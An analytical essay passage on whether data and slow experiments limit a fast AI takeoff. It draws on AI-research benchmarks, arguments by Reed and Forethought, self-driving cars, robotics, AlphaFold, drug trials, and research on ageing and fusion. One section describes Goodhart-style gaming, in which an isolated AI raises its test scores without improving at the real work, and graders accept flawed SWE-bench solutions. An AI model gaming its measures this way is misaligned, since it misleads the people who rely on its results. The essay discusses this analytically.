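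Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The tasks had no solutions online, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training for this skill directly. If they are right, models have learned to choose experiments well from little data on how people do it, which counts against Reed's argument as it applies to this part of research.

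The benchmark also gives some idea of how far thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it became about 1.38 times as efficient (interval 0.86 to 2.18, so the real gain might be zero) and cost 53% more. They also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to use compute to find it. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

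These gains depend partly on a clear score. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had worked with the score visible, which put the model at a disadvantage. Still, real AI research seldom comes with a reliable score. The final results also improved much more slowly than efficiency, doubling relative to the expert level every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

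Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for new ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. Most of the good submissions combined known methods. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may have been too short to require it. These results therefore can't show whether AI systems would struggle with techniques that nobody has written about.

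## Must AI still gather data from the world outside the data centre?

Even if AI systems took over AI research and a lack of data barely slowed them, they would still have no experience of running a factory, negotiating a contract or testing a drug on patients. Critics and defenders of fast takeoff disagree about how much these systems would have to learn outside the data centre and how long that would take.

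### Reed's argument from practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, grants that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that this would not quickly produce a system superhuman at everything else, because AI systems get good at what they practise. He points to the supplier Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week building an RL environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model.

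Practice requires a supply of problems and a way to tell whether an attempt worked, and Reed thinks AI companies lack both for most jobs. The web is full of advice about work but has few records of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. Reed says Claude writes well about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks that here, as in AI research, better sample efficiency wouldn't help where the data don't exist.

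He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed but developers had the same talent and computing power. He guesses that progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is 5 million people working full time for a year. He thinks most other jobs are in this position now.

Reed doesn't show how he reached that figure, and programming may be a poor choice for the test. Even without the internet, a system could learn to program by trial and error, because a computer would run its code and show the result. The test is more convincing for most other jobs, which don't offer feedback like that.

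The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A school judged only on exam results, for example, can raise them by drilling pupils on old papers. Reed expects an isolated AI to do something similar, improving its scores on its own tests without getting better at the work. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test.

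Reed is less sure of his last argument, that some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers haven't yet decided whether they will like a new restaurant, so nobody can look up the answer and a simulation can't supply it. Reed calls this a "Hayekian point", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people want is scattered among them and that prices bring it together. But human entrepreneurs face the same uncertainty, and an AI could outdo them without predicting a market perfectly.

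### Do learning algorithms carry over?

Forethought agrees that AI would need data from real jobs, but expects that AI would need no more than a person does. The software intelligence explosion would first produce a far more efficient learning algorithm, which would then learn the jobs.

Critics doubt that an algorithm developed on virtual tasks would work on real ones. Forethought replies that these critics confuse trained models with learning algorithms. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced strong players of both games. Developers designed the transformer for text, but it also learns from images and sound. Humans evolved their ability to learn as hunters on the savannah, and the same ability lets them learn string theory.

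These examples show that a good method usually works in a new field, but they don't show that it stays as efficient there. In 2020 Google researchers trained a transformer to recognise images. With about 1.3 million pictures it did slightly worse than networks designed for images, and it overtook them only with far larger datasets. But within months, researchers at Facebook closed most of the gap by using better training methods rather than more data.

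Forethought suggests developing learning methods on coding and mathematics, then checking whether they also work on *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and a few real jobs. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good general learner from a bad one without a wide range of real problems. AI companies could start checking this now by measuring how many examples a new method needs in fields its designers never used.

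### Would four months of recording be enough?

If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, Forethought estimates, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months. The sum is correct:

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 working years

If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded 700 hours of work each, the recordings would cover about eight 40-year careers per occupation. The standard American list has 867 occupations, so paying each person $50 an hour would cost about $30 billion in total. That looks manageable, since AI companies already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing.

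But 333 years recorded side by side differ from long experience. No recording would last more than four months, so none would follow a bank loan from approval to default five years later. Rare events are also a problem. If an emergency happens once in 1,000 working years, the chance that it appears anywhere in the recordings is

1 − e^(−333/1,000) ≈ 28%

Accident reports and simulators could fill some of these gaps, as they do in the training of pilots.

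Recordings also leave out much of what skilled people notice and their reasons for acting. The magazine Transformer describes such recordings as probably too unstructured for present training methods. Reed told the magazine that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to collect enough data, and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects such problems to add several years to a takeoff. Forethought accepts that to learn a job only one person does, an AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice. Human apprentices learn unwritten skills this way, so an AI that learns as efficiently as a person should be able to as well, though it might have to wait just as long for the relevant situations to arise.

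Forethought is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data. AI firms currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. An AI firm could offer companies more than they earn from their data, but Forethought gives an example in a footnote of how such a deal might still fail. Three sandwich companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls something scarce and takes $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they had before. When all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less, so it would do better to refuse and take $4.

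Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It expects many companies to accept exclusive deals, in which the AI trained on a company's data works only for that company. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. But exclusive deals undermine the 300-year calculation, because a company with 20 people in a job would produce fewer than seven years of recordings in four months. Forethought concedes that learning would be slower than with pooled data.

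### Twenty years of self-driving cars

Driving is the best-documented case of AI learning a job in the physical world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with AlphaZero. In both cases, better software produced better data, which improved the software again. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades. A crash, unlike a lost game of chess, can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last.

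Self-driving cars now work at scale. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to the journalist Joshua Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It passed 300 million autonomous miles in October, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* ("Waymo passes 300 million autonomous miles, but losses soar"). In February, Waymo (2026) reported 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles and called its record statistically better than that of human drivers.

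The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars keep meeting unfamiliar situations they are not prepared to handle. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles, partly to find such situations before they happen on the road. Yet its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls driverless experience irreplaceable, because simulations can underrepresent surprises. Waymo has a commercial reason to stress this, since its miles are an advantage over its rivals. Waymo also uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, so general knowledge can replace some driving experience.

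Forethought's Tom Davidson takes people's fast learning as proof that a better algorithm could need far less data than Waymo did. But learning to drive and proving that the driver is safe take different amounts of data. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no more deadly than human drivers. If people cause r deaths per mile, the distance is

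n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts Waymo's driving at about 6 million miles a week in late November 2026, so the test would take 46 weeks. A fleet 100 times larger could finish in just over three days, but it would expose far more people to an unproven driver. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this limit, and a more efficient learner doesn't remove it. Minor crashes are more common, so they give evidence earlier, but they are only a guide to the rate of fatal ones.

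### Robots that walk and robots that fold laundry

Robots learn quickly where simulators are accurate. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues took 20 minutes to train a four-legged robot to walk over uneven ground by simulating thousands of copies at once, and the skill transferred to the real machine. Cloth, food and crowded kitchens are much harder to simulate, so companies that want robots to handle them collect examples in the real world.

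In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of real-world data on handling objects, about 46 years of one person's waking life, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Forethought's recording plan would produce 700,000 hours for one job, more than twice Generalist AI's total, though video of people working lacks the exact movements and forces that robot data can include.

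In April 2025 another company, Physical Intelligence, showed that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it still made mistakes. The company had trained the model on only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework, in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and from the web. The result supports Forethought's view that a learner with broad knowledge needs less practice at each job, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn a trade as quickly as a person.

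### When old measurements are enough

Recordings of skilled workers capture what people already know how to do, so they don't contain a cure that nobody has found. The pace of discovery depends on whether existing measurements are enough to answer the question and, if not, how long new ones take.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, shows how much AI can learn from existing measurements. Biologists had been adding structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold's second version on about 170,000 of them. Measuring them again would cost about $17 billion, based on the archive's estimate of roughly $100,000 each. Training took under two weeks. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scores around 90 are close to laboratory accuracy. By 2022 DeepMind had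 published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Computation thus beat the robotic measurement that Leitl had hoped for in 2002, but only because it could draw on 50 years of measurements. A good learning algorithm might not have needed all of them. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained an open-source copy of AlphaFold on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, and it was almost as accurate as the version trained on the full set.

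AlphaFold still depends on data about each new protein. It compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, and its accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 of them. Few other questions in biology have such a large archive of answers in a standard format. No similar archive lists which drugs slow ageing in people, because hardly anyone has run the trials.

### When trials set the pace

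Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug called rentosertib. This took about 18 months and produced a candidate by early 2021. *Nature Medicine* published the first trial designed to look for benefits in patients in June 2025. After 12 weeks, average lung capacity had risen by 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is promising but comes from only 71 patients in four groups. Even if the design had taken no time, the roughly six years from the start of the project to the published result would have been only about a quarter shorter.

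Success rates also suggest that AI has helped more with chemistry than with finding out what causes disease. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted drugs discovered with AI that had finished trials by the end of 2023. Of 24 drugs, 21 (88%) had passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. Four of ten had passed the second phase, which tests for signs that a drug works. This is close to the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion.

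Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. A standard formula supports him. If a drug multiplies the death rate by h, the number of deaths a trial must observe to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect is about

d = 31.4 / (ln h)²

A trial of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth (h = 0.8) must record about 630 deaths, while a trial of one that halves it must record 65. If 50 participants die each year, the first trial takes more than 12 years and the second about 16 months. An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore shorten the trials.

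Amodei's example of a fast trial also shows how waiting for infections limits a vaccine trial's speed. He notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months and says two months was arguably possible. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020. Its main trial began in late July with 30,000 volunteers, and it took until mid-November for 95 of them to catch the disease. To finish in two months, researchers would have had to infect volunteers deliberately, or regulators would have had to accept weaker evidence.

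### How much faster does Amodei expect biology to go?

Amodei expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but is "very skeptical" that it could produce 100 years' worth in one year. Researchers have to run some experiments in sequence, using each result to plan the next. Ten rounds of six-month animal experiments take at least five years, however many laboratories take part. A better scientist might need fewer rounds, but could do little to shorten a round whose length depends on how fast mice age.

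As evidence that more intelligence would help, Amodei says biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Part of that delay was due to missing data. In 1987 Japanese researchers had seen only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. The link to immunity emerged in 2005, after enough viruses had been sequenced for biologists to match parts of the pattern to viral DNA, and an experiment confirmed it in 2007. A brilliant reader in 1990 would not have had that evidence, though one in 2005 might have reached gene editing well before biologists did in 2012.

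One of Amodei's medical forecasts also goes beyond his own assumptions. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks AI-driven progress could cut them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. The trend alone therefore doesn't support his forecast, though he may expect AI to achieve more than human researchers would have in a century.

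### Cancer, ageing and fusion in 2025 and 2026

Kelly's essay on thinkism used cancer, ageing and fusion as examples of problems that thought alone can't solve. AI has since contributed to research on all three.

In October 2025 Google and Yale University reported that a model trained on data from single cells had screened more than 4,000 drugs on a computer. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumours more visible to the immune system when a low level of a certain immune signal was already present. Tests on human cells in a dish confirmed the prediction. The model had produced a useful hypothesis from existing data, but tests in a dish can't show whether the treatment helps patients.

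AI has also helped doctors detect cancer, but testing it took years. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening enrolled more than 100,000 women from 2021 to 2022. The model could read a scan in seconds, but the researchers then had to wait two years for cancers to appear between screenings. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

Work on ageing is further from reaching patients. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that a language model had redesigned two of the proteins that can return adult cells to a youthful state. In the laboratory, the redesigned proteins raised markers of that change more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins. Researchers have to follow people for years to find out whether a drug slows ageing. *Transformer* suggests that AI might have to wait 60 years, but this is probably too pessimistic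 because trials can enrol people who are already old. A proposed American trial of the diabetes drug metformin would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological measure of ageing that would give answers sooner, but researchers would need long studies to show that the measure predicts health and survival.

In fusion, AI has mostly helped physicists plan and control experiments. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California first got more energy from a fusion target than its lasers delivered. Before the attempt, a model trained on simulations and past shots had given it a 74% chance of success. Brian Spears and colleagues published the method in 2025. That year the facility produced 8.6 megajoules from a 2.08-megajoule laser pulse, still far less than the electricity the lasers consume. DeepMind began working in 2025 with Commonwealth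 Fusion Systems, whose SPARC reactor was due to start in 2027. DeepMind can train its software on a simulated reactor, but physicists won't know how well the simulation matches SPARC until they switch it on.

### Where the experiment version stands now

Kelly was right that these problems would need new experiments, but AlphaFold shows that he underestimated what better analysis could find in old ones. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the delay comes from natural processes. Patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug for only 12 weeks of the four years between choosing the molecule and publishing the result. Most of the rest went on manufacturing, safety tests, recruiting patients and paperwork, some of which better planning could shorten. Studies of ageing are much harder to shorten, because most of the wait is for the ageing that researchers want to measure.

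The experiment version of the objection is also a weaker argument against fast takeoff than against instant cures. AI systems could become far better at research within months and then spend years waiting for trials. Slow experiments would limit the takeoff itself only if AI needed them to become more capable, for instance to build new chips or, as Reed argues, to become good at anything besides AI research.

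Nobody has measured how many rounds of experiments a much better scientist could avoid in biology. Researchers could run a test modelled on *TasteVal*, giving AI systems and biologists the same automated laboratory and question, then counting how many rounds each needed to answer it.
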